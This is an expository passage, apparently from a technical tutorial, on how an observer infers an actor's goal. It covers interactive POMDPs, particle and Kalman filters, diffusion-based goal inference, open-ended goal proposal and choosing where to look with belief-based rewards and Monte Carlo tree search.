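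Alice's goal may also concern someone else's beliefs. If she wants to surprise Eve with the cake, she will hide it in a bag before she reaches the party. To recognise this goal, the observer has to represent what Alice thinks Eve will believe. When Alice wants to hide something from the observer, the keyhole assumption no longer holds.

### Actors that react to the observer

In the simplest case, the actor responds to the observer's position without thinking about what the observer knows. A worker might step aside for a robot, for example. The actor's movement then depends on u, and the prediction becomes:

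pₜ(s, g) = Σₛ′ P(s | s′, g, uₜ₋₁) × jₜ₋₁(s′, g)

The observer knows its own position, so the recursion still works and the table doesn't grow. But the observer needs to know how actors with each goal would react to it, which is harder to learn than how they behave when left alone.

An observer that ignores how the actor reacts to being watched can be badly overconfident. In the five-cell corridor, an observer that sees the actor step left from cell 3 is 89% sure of goal L. Suppose instead that the observer stands at the right-hand end and the actor is shy, so it steps left with probability 0.9 if it wants L but also with probability 0.6 if it wants R. The same step then makes L only 60% likely. An observer using the old model would still be 89% sure, because it would mistake the actor's shyness for evidence of its goal.

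### Actors that reason about the observer

An actor may also consider what the observer believes. The standard model for this is the interactive POMDP, which Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi introduced in 2005 in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*. It adds a model of the other agent to the hidden state, including that agent's beliefs and what it wants. For an observer that has just taken action d, the update can be written as:

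jₜ(w, m, g) ∝ P(oₜ | w, uₜ) × Σ jₜ₋₁(w′, m′, g) × π̂(a | m′, g) × P(w | w′, a, d) × P(m | m′, a, w, d)

This update is similar to the earlier one for an actor with beliefs, but m now includes what the actor believes about the observer. For each possible m′ and g, the observer solves the actor's planning problem to work out what the actor would do. It then predicts how both agents' actions change the world, weights the result by the likelihood of its latest observation, and updates the actor's belief for each observation the actor might have made.

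The actor's planning problem can contain a model of the observer, which can contain a model of the actor, and so on. The framework limits this nesting to a fixed depth. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the physical world and treats the other agent's actions as noise. A level-1 agent models the other as level 0, and a level-2 agent can model the other as level 1.

With an intruder and a guard, the levels might work like this:

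- A level-0 intruder heads for its target as if the guard moved at random.
- A level-1 guard infers the target from the intruder's route.
- A level-2 intruder expects this and chooses a route that fits several targets.
- A level-3 guard expects the ambiguous route and gives it less weight as evidence.

Baker and colleagues describe their food-truck model as a special case of an interactive POMDP in which the observer models the student but the student doesn't model the observer.

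Stopping at a fixed level makes the calculation finite, but the observer cannot represent an actor that reasons at the observer's own level or above. The amount of computation also rises steeply with the level. If each agent considers ten possible models of the other at every level, an observer at level 3 may need to solve about 1,000 planning problems. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2014) reduces the work of tracking beliefs by sampling them at each level, but doesn't reduce the number of policies an agent has to consider.

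An actor that knows it is being observed may want to make its goal obvious. *Action Selection for Transparent Planning* (MacNally, Lipovetzky and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a robot that has to spell BASH with lettered blocks while a human observer thinks it might be spelling HABS. The most efficient first moves are the same for both words. The robot instead picks up the S, which an efficient robot would do at that point only for BASH, and builds ASH on top of the B. This takes extra moves because the robot has to take the blocks apart again before it can finish.

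To make its goal clear, the robot simulates how each action will change the observer's belief about that goal. The observer doesn't have to know that the robot is trying to be clear. It can assume that the robot is acting efficiently, and the robot will choose actions that lead an observer with that assumption to infer the correct goal. An actor can use the same kind of reasoning to mislead an observer.

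### Influencing the actor so that it reveals its goal

If the actor responds to the observer, the observer can try to bring about situations in which the actor's next move will be informative. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, call these situations critical decision points. They score each state by how much the likely next actions differ between goals:

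M(s) = Σ D(π̂(· | s, g), π̂(· | s, g′))

The sum runs over every pair of goals, and D measures the difference between two sets of action probabilities. If the person would take the same action under every goal, M is zero. The robot looks several moves ahead, alternating its possible actions with the person's likely responses. It picks the sequence that best combines progress on the task with an informative next move by the person, takes the first action, and plans again.

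In a test of the method, a robot and a simulated person took turns preparing one of 30 recipes, and only the person knew which one. The robot started with jobs that many recipes need, such as fetching a spoon or common ingredients, which left the person with steps more specific to the recipe. Once the ingredients shared by a salad and a stew are on the counter, for example, the person has to put the kale in either the bowl or the pan.

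A recipe took 18.7 steps on average if nobody made a mistake. The table shows how many extra steps each method needed.

| Method | Average extra steps |
|---|---|
| Critical decision points, using the history of actions | 0.70 |
| Maximising information gain | 7.02 |
| Critical decision points, ignoring the history | 9.46 |
| Bayesian delegation, the method from *Too many cooks* | 11.0 |

The large difference between the two versions of the method shows how much the history matters here. Without it, the robot fetched combinations of items that no recipe uses together. The comparison with Bayesian delegation is less informative because Ghose and colleagues had to adapt that method to turn-taking and had it search two moves deep instead of four.

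The other test was hide-and-seek, in which a robot seeker had to catch a hider following one of several possible routes. Whenever the hider saw the seeker, it made a fixed evasive manoeuvre and then returned to its route. The seeker showed itself to drive the hider towards a critical decision point, then moved out of sight and watched which way the hider went.

In a laboratory version with physical robots, this seeker took 27 time steps on average to catch the hider. A seeker that explored at random took 39 steps longer, and one that only tried to get closer took 24 longer. The chasing seeker kept causing the hider to evade it, which made its estimate of the hider's route less accurate. By hiding at the right moment, the first seeker could watch the hider behave as if nobody was there, so the keyhole assumption in effect held for the moves that mattered most.

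In hide-and-seek, neither alternative method chose its moves to gain information, so the test doesn't show whether critical decision points work better than other ways of seeking information. The seeker also updated its belief only when it could see the hider, so it learned nothing from looking somewhere and not finding the hider.

The study also does not show how well the method would work on ordinary people. The simulated cooks and hiders behaved in ways the robot's models already included, and one of the researchers played the human in the trials with physical robots. A person who noticed what the robot was doing might respond in a way that none of its models included.

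## Approximating the belief when it is too large to compute exactly

An ordinary computer can update the exact table of 4,800 entries for the 20 × 20 grid thousands of times per second. So the observer has little to gain from approximating, even if it repeats the update for many imagined futures when planning where to look.

Continuous motion makes the table far larger. Anschel and Keren describe the actor with five numbers: two for its position, two for its velocity and one for its heading. Splitting each into 100 intervals would give 10 billion states for every goal. Adding objects also makes the table larger. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) includes a test problem about attacks on up to ten computer servers, which has around 10³⁰ states. If the goals are open-ended, the observer can't even write out the table,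 because it has no complete list of goals.

### How a particle filter works

A particle filter replaces the table with a sample of guesses, called particles. Here each particle is a pair of hidden state and goal, such as "in cell 2, wants L". Fearnhead and Künsch (2017), in *Particle Filters and Data Assimilation*, describe the basic version, which repeats three operations:

1. Propagate: move each particle at random, using the actor model for that particle's goal.
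2. Reweight: give each particle a weight equal to the probability of the new observation if the actor were in that particle's state.
3. Resample: draw a new set of the same size, picking particles with probability proportional to their weights. Heavy particles get several copies and light ones tend to disappear.

In the five-cell corridor, the observer might start with 1,000 particles in cell 3, half for each goal. After one step, about 400 of the L particles are in cell 2, with 50 each in cells 3 and 4. About 400 of the R particles are in cell 4, with 50 each in cells 2 and 3. The sensor aimed at cell 4 stays silent, so each particle in cell 4 gets a weight of 0.1 and every other particle gets 0.95. The weights add up to about 432.5 for L and 135 for R, so the probability of L is 0.762, as in the exact calculation. Resampling then leaves about 762 L particles and 238 R particles.

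The amount of computation grows with the number of particles, not the number of states. The actor model can be any program that generates moves, since the filter only has to run it. Non-detections need no special treatment, as the example shows.

Approximating the belief with particles introduces random error. If 1,000 independent particles represent a goal belief of 50%, the estimate is typically off by about 1.6 percentage points, and halving the error takes four times as many particles. Uneven weights make the error larger. The effective sample size, 1 / Σw², is a common measure of this effect, where the weights w add up to 1. After the silence in the corridor, the 1,000 particles have an effective sample size of about 643, which means they are about as accurate as 643 equally weighted ones.

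### How a goal can disappear

Resampling copies particles, and the copies are useful only if they later separate. Their positions soon do, because the actor model moves each copy at random, but their goals stay the same for the whole episode. If resampling removes the last particle with a particular goal, no later observation can restore that goal.

The same problem arises when estimating fixed parameters. *The Extended Parameter Filter* (2013) explains that repeated resampling eventually removes all but one of the initially sampled values, and that the remaining value is very unlikely to be correct. *On Particle Methods for Parameter Estimation in State-Space Models* (Kantas, Doucet and colleagues, 2014) also concludes that standard particle methods fail when a model has unknown fixed parameters. The problem is milder with a short list of goals because many particles start with the right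 one, but the filter can still lose it.

A particle filter can assign a goal zero probability by chance, whereas the exact table does so only if an observation was impossible under that goal. If a goal has 2% of the weight and the filter draws 100 particles independently, there is a 13% chance that none of them has that goal.

A particle filter can lose a goal even when there is no evidence against it. Suppose two goals are equally likely, the actor is on a stretch of road that leads to both, and the filter resamples 100 particles at every step. The split between the goals drifts at random, like the frequency of a gene in a small population. On average, one goal has no particles left after about 140 steps, and there is a 50% chance that the lost goal is the true one.

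Many filters therefore resample only when the effective sample size falls below a threshold. This slows the drift but doesn't stop it. A sighting that shows where the actor is can make the weights uneven enough to trigger resampling, even if it favours neither goal.

### Reserving particles or adding new ones

If the list of goals is short, the observer can run a separate particle filter for each goal and resample only within it. The average weight ŵ(g) in a goal's filter, before resampling, estimates the probability of the latest observation under that goal. The observer uses it to update the goal belief:

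bₜ(g) ∝ bₜ₋₁(g) × ŵ(g)

In the corridor, the averages are about 0.865 for L and 0.27 for R, which again gives L a probability of 0.762. No goal can run out of particles, however unlikely it becomes. But improbable goals take as much computation as probable ones, so 20 goals with 1,000 particles each need 20,000 particles.

*HINT-Blimp* (Koley, Greenberg and colleagues, 2026) does not reserve particles. It describes a robotic blimp that infers where a person wants it to go from pushes and spoken commands such as "go left". Each particle holds one candidate destination and a path shape. The filter adds random noise to the shape but never changes the destination, and it resamples all the particles together. The blimp identified the destination within five pushes or commands in 86% of 300 trials. After a spoken command, the method gives every destination some probability, even one in the opposite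 direction, but resampling could still remove a destination.

Another remedy is to add new particles during the episode. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues do this by proposing a new goal for an existing particle, favouring goals close to where the actor was last seen. They simulate how the actor would have behaved under that goal, then accept or reject the change using a rule that compares the old and new explanations of everything observed so far. This can restore a goal that the filter had dropped, but the observer has to keep its past observations, which the exact recursion doesn't require.

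Adding particles without checking them against past observations takes less computation, but it discards evidence. Suppose the observer has reduced the probability of R to 1%. If it replaces a tenth of its particles with new ones split evenly between L and R, the probability of R rises to about 6% with no new observation. This in effect assumes that the actor sometimes picks a new goal.

When the goal is a point in continuous space, the observer can instead move each particle's goal slightly at every step. *Nested ensemble Kalman filter for static parameter inference in nonlinear state-space models* (2025) notes that methods of this kind can be sensitive to their settings. Movements that are too small leave the particles bunched together, while movements that are too large make the filter lose information from earlier observations.

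### Calculating part of the belief exactly

An observer can often reduce the random error by sampling only the part of the belief that it can't calculate. Each particle then holds a value for the sampled part and an exact probability distribution over the rest. This method is called Rao-Blackwellisation. Doucet, de Freitas and colleagues (2013) showed in *Rao-Blackwellised Particle Filtering for Dynamic Bayesian Networks* that it gives more accurate estimates than standard particle filters.

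For movement, the exact part is often a Kalman filter, which represents the actor's position by a bell curve. If the motion is linear and all the errors follow bell curves, the belief after each observation is another bell curve, and simple formulas give its exact mean and variance.

Suppose an actor on a straight road should now be at 10 metres if it is going to the station and at 6 metres if it is going to the school. Both predictions have a variance of 4. A sensor whose error has a variance of 1 reads 12 metres. The Kalman filter for the station moves its estimate 4/(4 + 1) = 80% of the way towards the reading, to 11.6 metres. To compare the goals, the observer calculates how probable the reading was under each prediction, using the combined variance of 5. The reading was about 25 times as probable under the station prediction, so the odds on the station rise by that factor.

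When there are only a few possible goals, the observer can run one Kalman filter per goal instead of using particles. Ahmad, Murphy and colleagues (2015) do this for objects such as ships in *Bayesian Intent Prediction in Object Tracking Using Bridging Distributions*. They model each path as a random route that must end at its destination, and use Kalman filtering to calculate how well the track so far fits each possible destination.

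A bank of Kalman filters handles two cases poorly that matter to a moving observer, because each filter represents the belief as a single bell curve. The actor may have gone either way round a building, or the observer may have looked somewhere and not detected the actor, which lowers the probability there and leaves a shape that is no longer a bell curve. Particles can represent the belief in both cases.

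### Inferring a goal's place, size and arrival time

Wang, Guralnik and Dixon (2025), in *Rao-Blackwellized particle filter for agent's intention inference*, treat the goal as a circle that could be anywhere in an arena. Each particle holds the circle's centre, its radius and the time by which the actor intends to arrive. For each particle, a Kalman filter tracks the actor's position, assuming that circle and arrival time are correct.

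The actor model says that the actor heads straight for the centre and slows down as it gets closer:

velocity = −λ × (position − centre) + disturbance

λ = max{2d/r, ln(2R/r)/T}

Here d is the largest possible disturbance and R is the radius of the arena. This value of λ is high enough to get the actor inside the circle on time and keep it there.

When the effective sample size falls below a threshold N₀, the filter keeps the N₀ heaviest particles and copies them in proportion to their weights, rounding down. Rounding leaves some places empty, which the filter fills with new particles at random positions. This lets it search parts of the arena where no particles remained, but the new particles get the same weight as the copies even though they haven't been tested against any earlier readings.

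Wang and colleagues ran 100 simulations with 1,200 particles. The actor started at least 10 metres from the centre of its goal and had an arrival time of at least 20 seconds. The table compares estimates from all the particles with those from only the heaviest ones.

| Average result | Heaviest particles | All particles |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the estimate met the accuracy threshold and stayed there | 3.28 s | 3.28 s |
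| Final error in position | 0.225 m | 0.231 m |
| Final error in radius | 0.264 m | 0.274 m |
| Final error in arrival time | 0.729 s | 0.732 s |

Particles with little weight add almost nothing to the approximation of the belief. Wang and colleagues argue against reducing the belief to one average goal. If three circles that are far apart are equally likely to be the goal, their average position may lie outside all of them.

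The result for position is plausible, because the actor heads straight for the centre. The results for radius and arrival time are harder to explain. In this model, the two affect the actor's movement only through λ, so an observer can't distinguish combinations that give the same λ. With the tests' disturbance limit of 0.2 and an arena radius of up to about 1.5 kilometres, a circle with a radius of 1 metre gives a λ of 0.4 for every arrival time of 20 seconds or more, so the movement contains no information about which of those times is correct. The small error may be partly due to a narrow range of candidate times.

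In its published equations, the filter also scores each reading against the position estimate after the Kalman filter has already moved that estimate towards the reading. This is unusual, and it makes bad predictions look better than they were. In the example of the station and the school, the odds would rise by a factor of 1.9 instead of 25, so the filter learns more slowly than it should.

The simulated actor followed the motion law the filter assumed, and the observer received a noisy position at every step. Wang and colleagues did not run an ordinary particle filter for comparison, so the tests don't show how much Rao-Blackwellisation helped. *Quantifying Trade-Offs Between Stability and Goal-Obfuscation* (2026) builds on this filter to study an actor that tries to hide its goal, which breaks the keyhole assumption.

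### Learning whole paths with a diffusion model

Particle filters and Kalman filters both need to be given an actor model. Anschel and Keren's method, WoRD, learns one from recorded paths using a diffusion model, a neural network that learns to remove noise. They add random noise to each recorded path in up to 100 small steps, then train the network to reverse the process given the path's goal. Starting from pure noise, the trained network can produce a plausible path around obstacles to any candidate goal.

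WoRD runs a separate sequence of noise-removing steps, or chain, for each goal. When a new observation arrives, each chain does the following:

1. It takes the path it estimated last time and adds back some of the noise, up to step 20 of 100.
2. It removes the noise again. At each step, it also shifts the path in the direction that would make the observations so far more probable.
3. It calculates the probability of the observations given the finished path. The method averages this over 50 sampled paths per goal.
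4. It stores the path for the next update.

Bayes' rule then combines the chains' scores with the prior:

P(goal | observations) ∝ P(goal) × average of P(observations | path)

Because every goal keeps its own chain, resampling cannot eliminate any of them. The score is only approximate, however, because WoRD has already adjusted the paths to fit the observations, which tends to make a poor goal score higher than it should. The average would estimate P(observations | goal) correctly if the network had produced the paths without seeing the observations.

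Anschel and Keren use four measures, because a method can often name the right goal and still be far too sure when it is wrong:

- Accuracy is the share of time steps at which the most probable goal is the true one.
- The Brier score adds up the squared errors in the goal probabilities and averages the total over time. The error for each goal is the difference between its probability and 1 if it is the true goal, or 0 if it isn't. A perfect score is 0 and complete certainty in a wrong goal scores 2. With four goals, giving each 25% scores 0.75.
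- Worst-case support is the average probability of the true goal over the 10% of time steps where that probability is lowest. The technical name is conditional value at risk, or CVaR.
- The confident-and-wrong rate is the share of time steps at which the method gives at least 92% to a wrong goal.

One test used recordings of vehicles at three German roundabouts, where vehicles bound for different exits follow the same arc for much of the path. Anschel and Keren assume that the network is trained in the environment where it will be deployed, but in this test they always used a roundabout that was not in its training data.

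| Method | Accuracy | Brier score | Worst-case support | Confident and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance and heading only | 32.8% | 0.63 | 0.02 | 44.6% |
| Kalman filter per goal | 53.1% | 0.42 | 0.06 | 29.8% |
| Particle filter | 62.7% | 0.31 | 0.14 | 24.7% |
| Neural classifier | 63.4% | 0.32 | 0.05 | 48.4% |
| Diffusion, observations applied afterwards | 64.9% | 0.27 | 0.18 | 22.4% |
| WoRD | 71.3% | 0.22 | 0.34 | 14.1% |

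WoRD did best on all four measures. It also did so on pedestrians at four road junctions, where it was right 65.7% of the time, compared with 57.1% for the classifier, 54.2% for the particle filter and 31.4% for the Kalman filters.

In a simple simulation with three goals and one obstacle, where paths to different goals separate early, the classifier was right 88.4% of the time, compared with 84.6% for WoRD. Anschel and Keren attribute the classifier's overconfidence in other settings to its training, which rewards it for putting all the probability on the recorded goal even when the path so far fits several.

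The published figures contradict the definitions, though. A method that gives 92% probability to a wrong goal has also ranked that goal first, so its confident-and-wrong rate can't be higher than its error rate. But at the roundabouts, the classifier's error rate is 36.6% and its confident-and-wrong rate is 48.4%. WoRD's figures also conflict, because if it were confidently wrong at 14.1% of time steps, the true exit would have at most 8% probability at each of those steps, and worst-case support could not be as high as 0.34. Anschel and Keren may have calculated some measures differently or over different sets of time steps. The discrepancies don't affect WoRD's lead in accuracy, but they leave the size of its advantage in avoiding overconfidence uncertain.

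Part of WoRD's lead over the particle filter probably comes from its learned actor model. The particle filter used a hand-written model of motion, and Anschel and Keren blame that model for the filter's drop in accuracy on real data. A particle filter with a learned actor model might do better. The other diffusion method in the table provides a more controlled comparison. It uses the same network as WoRD but starts from pure noise at every update and applies the observations only after producing the paths. WoRD beats it by 6.4 percentage points in accuracy, so how WoRD uses the observations matters as well as what it has learned.

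WoRD is slower than the filters but fast enough for many uses. With four goals, an update takes 12.2 milliseconds, compared with 1.7 for the particle filter, 1.9 for the Kalman filters and 2.7 for the classifier. Starting from the previous path saves a lot of time, since the other diffusion method takes 199 milliseconds.

Anschel and Keren also tested what happens when the true goal is not among the candidates. In a world with two goals, they removed the true one and added two unrelated candidates. The Kalman filters assigned all the probability to a wrong goal in every episode. The particle filter ended with at least 90% on a wrong goal in 38% of episodes, and WoRD did so in only 3%. But WoRD still gave its top candidate 80% on average, so its output did not clearly show that every candidate was wrong.

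According to Anschel and Keren, WoRD needs a complete list of goals, extra computing time, and a known sensor model that changes smoothly with the actor's position. The smoothness requirement is a serious problem for an observer with a limited view. If the actor is either visible or hidden, the probability of a non-detection jumps between 0 and 1 at the edge of the view and is flat everywhere else, so a chain has no slope to follow when shifting its path. Anschel and Keren suggest replacing the jump with a smooth approximation. Non-detections could also enter through the final scoring step, which doesn't require smoothness, but few of the sampled paths might then fit what the observer saw.

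### Problems with many objects

When an actor has to collect keys, open doors or stack blocks, even working out the best action in every state can take too long. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues addressed this in 2020 with sequential inverse plan search. Each particle holds a goal and a partial plan. The method assumes the actor plans only a few steps ahead, acts, then plans again. The observer extends a particle's plan only when the actor has reached the end of it or is in a state the plan doesn't cover.

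This also lets the observer recognise goals from failed plans. In one example, an actor uses its only key on the first door it reaches and then can't get the gem it wants. An observer that expects short-sighted planning can still infer that the actor wants that gem, while one that expects actors to plan well might rule it out.

On the problem with 10³⁰ states and 20 goals, the method ranked the true goal first in 87% of cases after seeing three-quarters of the actions. It averaged 28 seconds per step. A method that tried to compute the best actions for every goal in advance took 1,069 seconds per step and did no better than chance, because its calculations hadn't converged. The researchers named the fixed, finite list of goals as a main limitation.

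### Goals that are not on a list

To handle open-ended goals, the observer has to propose candidates as it goes. In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024) studied a game in which a player stacks lettered blocks to spell an unknown word. Depending on the blocks, the player could spell between 145 and 807 words. At each step, their program completes the letters already stacked into likely words, then tests each word against all the moves so far. If the stack reads "ink", the program may propose "pink". If the player then puts a T on top of the P, which is still on the table, "pink" becomes unlikely because the player would have to move the T to reach the P.

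A new candidate receives this weight:

weight = P(goal and everything observed) / P(proposing this goal)

The numerator includes all the earlier moves, so a candidate proposed late is still weighted by the evidence that came before it. The denominator prevents a word from gaining probability just because the program proposes it often. If the program proposes one word ten times as often as another, each copy of that word gets a tenth of the weight it would otherwise have had.

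The program was about as accurate as an exact calculation over all the words while tracking far fewer of them. With only two particles, its guesses resembled those of 100 human players more closely than the exact calculation's guesses did. Like people, it sometimes held on to a wrong word that the early moves had suggested. That makes it a good model of human guessing, but an observer that needs reliable probabilities would do better with more particles.

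Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, use a language model to propose goals for a person steering a robot arm with a joystick. The model receives a description of the scene and suggests goals such as "open the oven". The program groups suggestions that mean the same thing and estimates how completely they cover what the model might suggest:

coverage = 1 − (number of goals suggested only once) / (total number of suggestions)

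The program stops asking the language model for goals when coverage reaches 95%, for example when only 2 of 40 suggestions appear just once. At that point the model is unlikely to suggest anything new, but the person's goal may still be missing from the suggestions. Each goal's initial weight is its share of the suggestions. The program then raises the weight of goals whose next movement points in the same direction as the joystick.

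Unlike the actor in most of this work, the person is expected to move on to new goals, so the program regularly replaces the whole set. It also caps every weight at 95%. The other goals therefore always share at least 5%, and if one of them holds all of that, evidence favoring it 19 to 1 is enough to make it as likely as the leading goal. The cap keeps the program from becoming too sure, but it also discards any evidence that would have taken a goal above 95%.

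Fu and colleagues tested the system with 12 people, 11 of whom preferred it to three alternatives, including steering without help. On tasks for which the robot had no prepared skills, people had to do all the steering at first, but everyone succeeded by the third attempt. Success rates and total times were similar to those for unaided steering, so the main benefit was less time spent on the joystick. The inference was easier than it would be for a distant actor who is often out of sight, because the participants wanted the robot to understand them and it received all their joystick inputs.

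If the joystick points more than 90 degrees away from the movement for every suggested goal, the robot stops helping and the language model takes this into account in its next suggestions. This check works poorly when the goals are spread out. With three goals spaced evenly around the robot on a table, every direction is within 60 degrees of one of them, so the check would never detect a missing goal.

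An observer can instead add "some other goal" to its list and give it a loose actor model, such as random movement. Suppose this hypothesis starts at 1% and gives each of four directions a 25% chance. The listed goals use the epsilon-greedy model from earlier, which gives 5% to each direction that isn't the best one. After four steps in directions that aren't best for any listed goal, the probability of "some other goal" rises to 86%. The observer still doesn't know what the actor wants, but it has a reason to propose new goals.

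## Choosing where to look next

An observer that can move has some control over the evidence it gets, because it can choose where to observe from. For each new position, the sensor model gives the probability of each possible reading. Before moving, the observer can run the update for every reading it might get there and compare the resulting beliefs.

In the five-cell corridor, taking the first reading at cell 4 will move the probability of L from 0.5 to either 0.762 or 0.156, while taking it at cell 3 will leave the probability unchanged. Cell 2 is as good as cell 4, by symmetry, and cells 1 and 5 are useless because the actor can't have reached them yet. Most choices are less clear-cut, so the observer needs a numerical measure of how good a belief is.

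### Scoring a belief

Zhang and colleagues start from the observer's confidence in the true goal, b(g*), where g* is the goal the actor really has. The observer can't calculate this, because it doesn't know g*. But it can calculate the average over all the goals, weighting each by the probability that it is the true one. That probability is b(g) again, so the goal belief appears twice:

R(j) = Σ b(g) × b(g) = Σ b(g)²

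The sum runs over the candidate goals. The reward is 1 when the observer is certain and 1/G when all G goals are equally likely. It equals 1 minus the Brier score the observer expects, so maximising the reward minimises the expected Brier score.

For cell 4, the expected reward after the reading is:

0.5675 × (0.762² + 0.238²) + 0.4325 × (0.156² + 0.844²) = 0.680

For cell 3 it is 0.5, the same as before the look.

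The more common choice is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits:

H(b) = −Σ b(g) × log₂ b(g)

Two equally likely goals have an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain goal has an entropy of 0. Watching cell 4 lowers the expected entropy of the goal belief from 1 bit to 0.719, so it provides 0.281 bits of information about the goal on average. Watching cell 3 provides no information about the goal.

The two measures agree in the corridor, but they can disagree when there are more than two goals. Suppose four goals are equally likely and the observer has time for one look. A camera would indicate the right goal 70% of the time and each wrong goal 10% of the time. A sensor on a gate would show for certain which two of the four goals are still possible.

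| Look | Resulting belief | Sum of squares | Information | Best guess is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.64 bits | 70% |
| Gate | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 1 bit | 50% |

The camera scores better on the sum of squares, and the gate scores better on entropy. An observer that has to act immediately should use the camera. One that can look again might do better with the gate, since a single yes-or-no reading could then resolve the remaining uncertainty.

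Both measures score the observer's own confidence, which is only as reliable as its models. The overconfident actor model from earlier gives a step towards the goal a probability of 0.98. With that model, the observer would expect a reward of 0.841 from watching cell 4, although watching it would be no more informative than before.

### Why these rewards make planning harder

In an ordinary POMDP, the reward depends on the state and the action, so the expected reward is a straight-line function of the belief. In the tiger problem, if the tiger is behind the left door with probability p, opening the right door has an expected reward of 10p − 100(1 − p). The value of any fixed plan is also a straight-line function of the belief, so a solver can store one line for each plan worth considering. The value of a belief is then the height of the highest line at that belief.

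The sum of squares and entropy are both curved, so no finite set of lines reproduces either exactly. Araya-López, Buffet and colleagues, in *A POMDP Extension with Belief-dependent Rewards* (2010), call a problem with a reward that depends on the agent's belief a ρPOMDP. They point out that it can express aims an ordinary POMDP can't. For example, a searcher can learn where a hidden object is without seeing it, by checking every other place, but a reward based only on the current state and action can't credit the searcher for knowing this.

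Araya-López and colleagues also show how to keep using the standard solvers. If the reward is convex, meaning that its graph curves upwards everywhere, then so is the value of the best plan. The solver can replace the reward curve with several of its tangents and take the highest one at each belief. For the sum of squares with two goals, tangents at probabilities of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 give an error of at most about 0.031. However, each planning step then generates five times as many lines before the solver discards the useless ones. Entropy is harder to approximate with tangents because its slope becomes infinite as a probability approaches zero, but they prove that the error stays bounded there too.

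Another way to get straight lines is to make the observer guess the goal at every step and give it 1 point for each correct guess. Its expected reward is the probability of the most likely goal. *Maximizing Information Gain in Partially Observable Environments via Prediction Reward* (2020) proves that, after adding a constant, this expected reward differs from negative entropy by at most ln(e + n − 1) − 1 for n goals, using natural logarithms. This bound is 0.31 for two goals, where entropy is at most 0.69, and 2.08 for 20 goals, where entropy is at most 3.00, so the guarantee is fairly weak when there are many goals.

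### Planning several looks ahead

The best look now can depend on what the observer could do afterwards. Zhang and colleagues therefore add up the rewards over future steps, which also favours becoming confident early. If V is the value of a belief and Q is the value of taking action a, then:

V(j, u) = R(j) + max Q(j, u, a)

Q(j, u, a) = γ × Σ P(u′ | u, a) × P(o | u′, j) × V(j′, u′)

The maximum is over the observer's actions. The sum runs over its possible next positions u′ and readings o, and j′ is the joint belief after that reading. The factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives less weight to later rewards. P(o | u′, j) requires no extra computation, because it is Zₜ, the number the update divides by.

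The corridor is small enough that we can calculate the effect of two looks exactly. Suppose the observer watches cell 4 first, and the actor then takes another step. The table gives the expected sum of squares after the second look.

| Next cell watched | If cell 4 was silent | If cell 4 fired |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.722 | 0.755 |
| 2 | 0.641 | 0.738 |
| 3 | 0.655 | 0.770 |
| 4 | 0.677 | 0.737 |
| 5 | 0.667 | 0.792 |
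| No look | 0.637 | 0.737 |

If cell 4 does not fire, the observer should check cell 1 next, because an actor heading for L has probably arrived there. If cell 4 fires, the observer should check cell 5. Watching cell 4 again would be almost useless, because an actor heading for R has probably moved on.

The best second look brings the reward to 0.753, averaged over the two readings. With γ = 1, watching cell 4 first is therefore worth 0.680 + 0.753 = 1.433, compared with 1.177 for watching cell 3 first, followed by its best second look.

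The table also shows that the reward for guessing leaves out some gains that the sum of squares includes. After the sensor reports nothing from cell 4, watching cell 3 raises the sum of squares from 0.637 to 0.655 but doesn't raise the chance of guessing right, because L will remain the likelier goal whatever the sensor reports.

Two looks in the corridor involve 100 combinations of cells and readings. In Zhang and colleagues' grids, the observer has four actions and up to 26 possible readings, one for each visible cell plus "not observed". Planning four steps ahead could involve 117 million combinations, so the observer can examine only a sample of them.

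### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search builds up a tree of possible futures by simulating them one at a time. In Zhang and colleagues' version, the tree alternates between two kinds of node. At a decision node, which holds a joint belief and an observer position, the observer chooses an action. At a chance node, the actor moves and a reading arrives. Each simulation goes as follows:

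1. Starting from the current belief, the search chooses an action by a rule that balances promising actions against neglected ones.
2. It runs the prediction step on the whole joint belief. It then draws a goal and an actor state from the result, moves the observer, and draws a reading from the sensor model.
3. It updates the joint belief with that reading, which leads to the next decision node.
4. It repeats these steps until it reaches a decision node that isn't in the tree yet. It adds the node and gives it a starting value equal to its immediate reward.
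5. It goes back up the path and updates the value of each node, averaging over the node's children and adding the immediate reward at each decision node.

The search samples a goal only to generate a realistic reading. It then updates the simulated observer's belief using the reading but not the goal, so the simulated observer can't become more confident than a real one would with the same reading.

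The rule in step 1, called UCB1, picks the action with the highest total of estimated value and exploration bonus:

estimated value + C × √(ln N / n)

N is the number of visits to the node, n is the number of times the search has tried this action there, and C sets how much it explores. Suppose the search has visited the first node in the corridor 50 times. Its 40 tries of cell 4 averaged 1.433, and its 4 tries of cell 3 averaged 1.177. With C = 1, the totals are 1.75 for cell 4 and 2.17 for cell 3, so the search tries cell 3 again. Each try shrinks cell 3's bonus, so if its average stays low, the search returns to cell 4.

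Averaging makes the estimates steadier, but the average includes results from poor actions the search tried while exploring. A good first move can therefore look worse than it is until the search has concentrated on the best follow-ups.

The search can use a belief-based reward because it updates the whole belief inside the tree. Thomas, Hutin and Buffet (2021) explain in *Monte Carlo Information-Oriented Planning* why the usual POMDP search can't use such a reward. It follows a single simulated state through each future and averages the rewards, which works for ordinary rewards because they are linear in the belief. But a node that has received only one simulated state appears to have a completely certain belief. In the corridor, the first simulation through any cell, even the useless cell 3, would produce a sum of squares of 1.

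Thomas and colleagues offer two solutions. The search can calculate the exact belief at each node, which it has to do only once. Or it can send a small batch of particles along with each simulated state, weight them by the reading, and add them to those already stored at the node. Neither approach needs a convex reward, so a museum guard, for instance, could receive a reward only when some location has more than a set probability of containing a visitor. In their experiments, both searches outperformed short-sighted methods.

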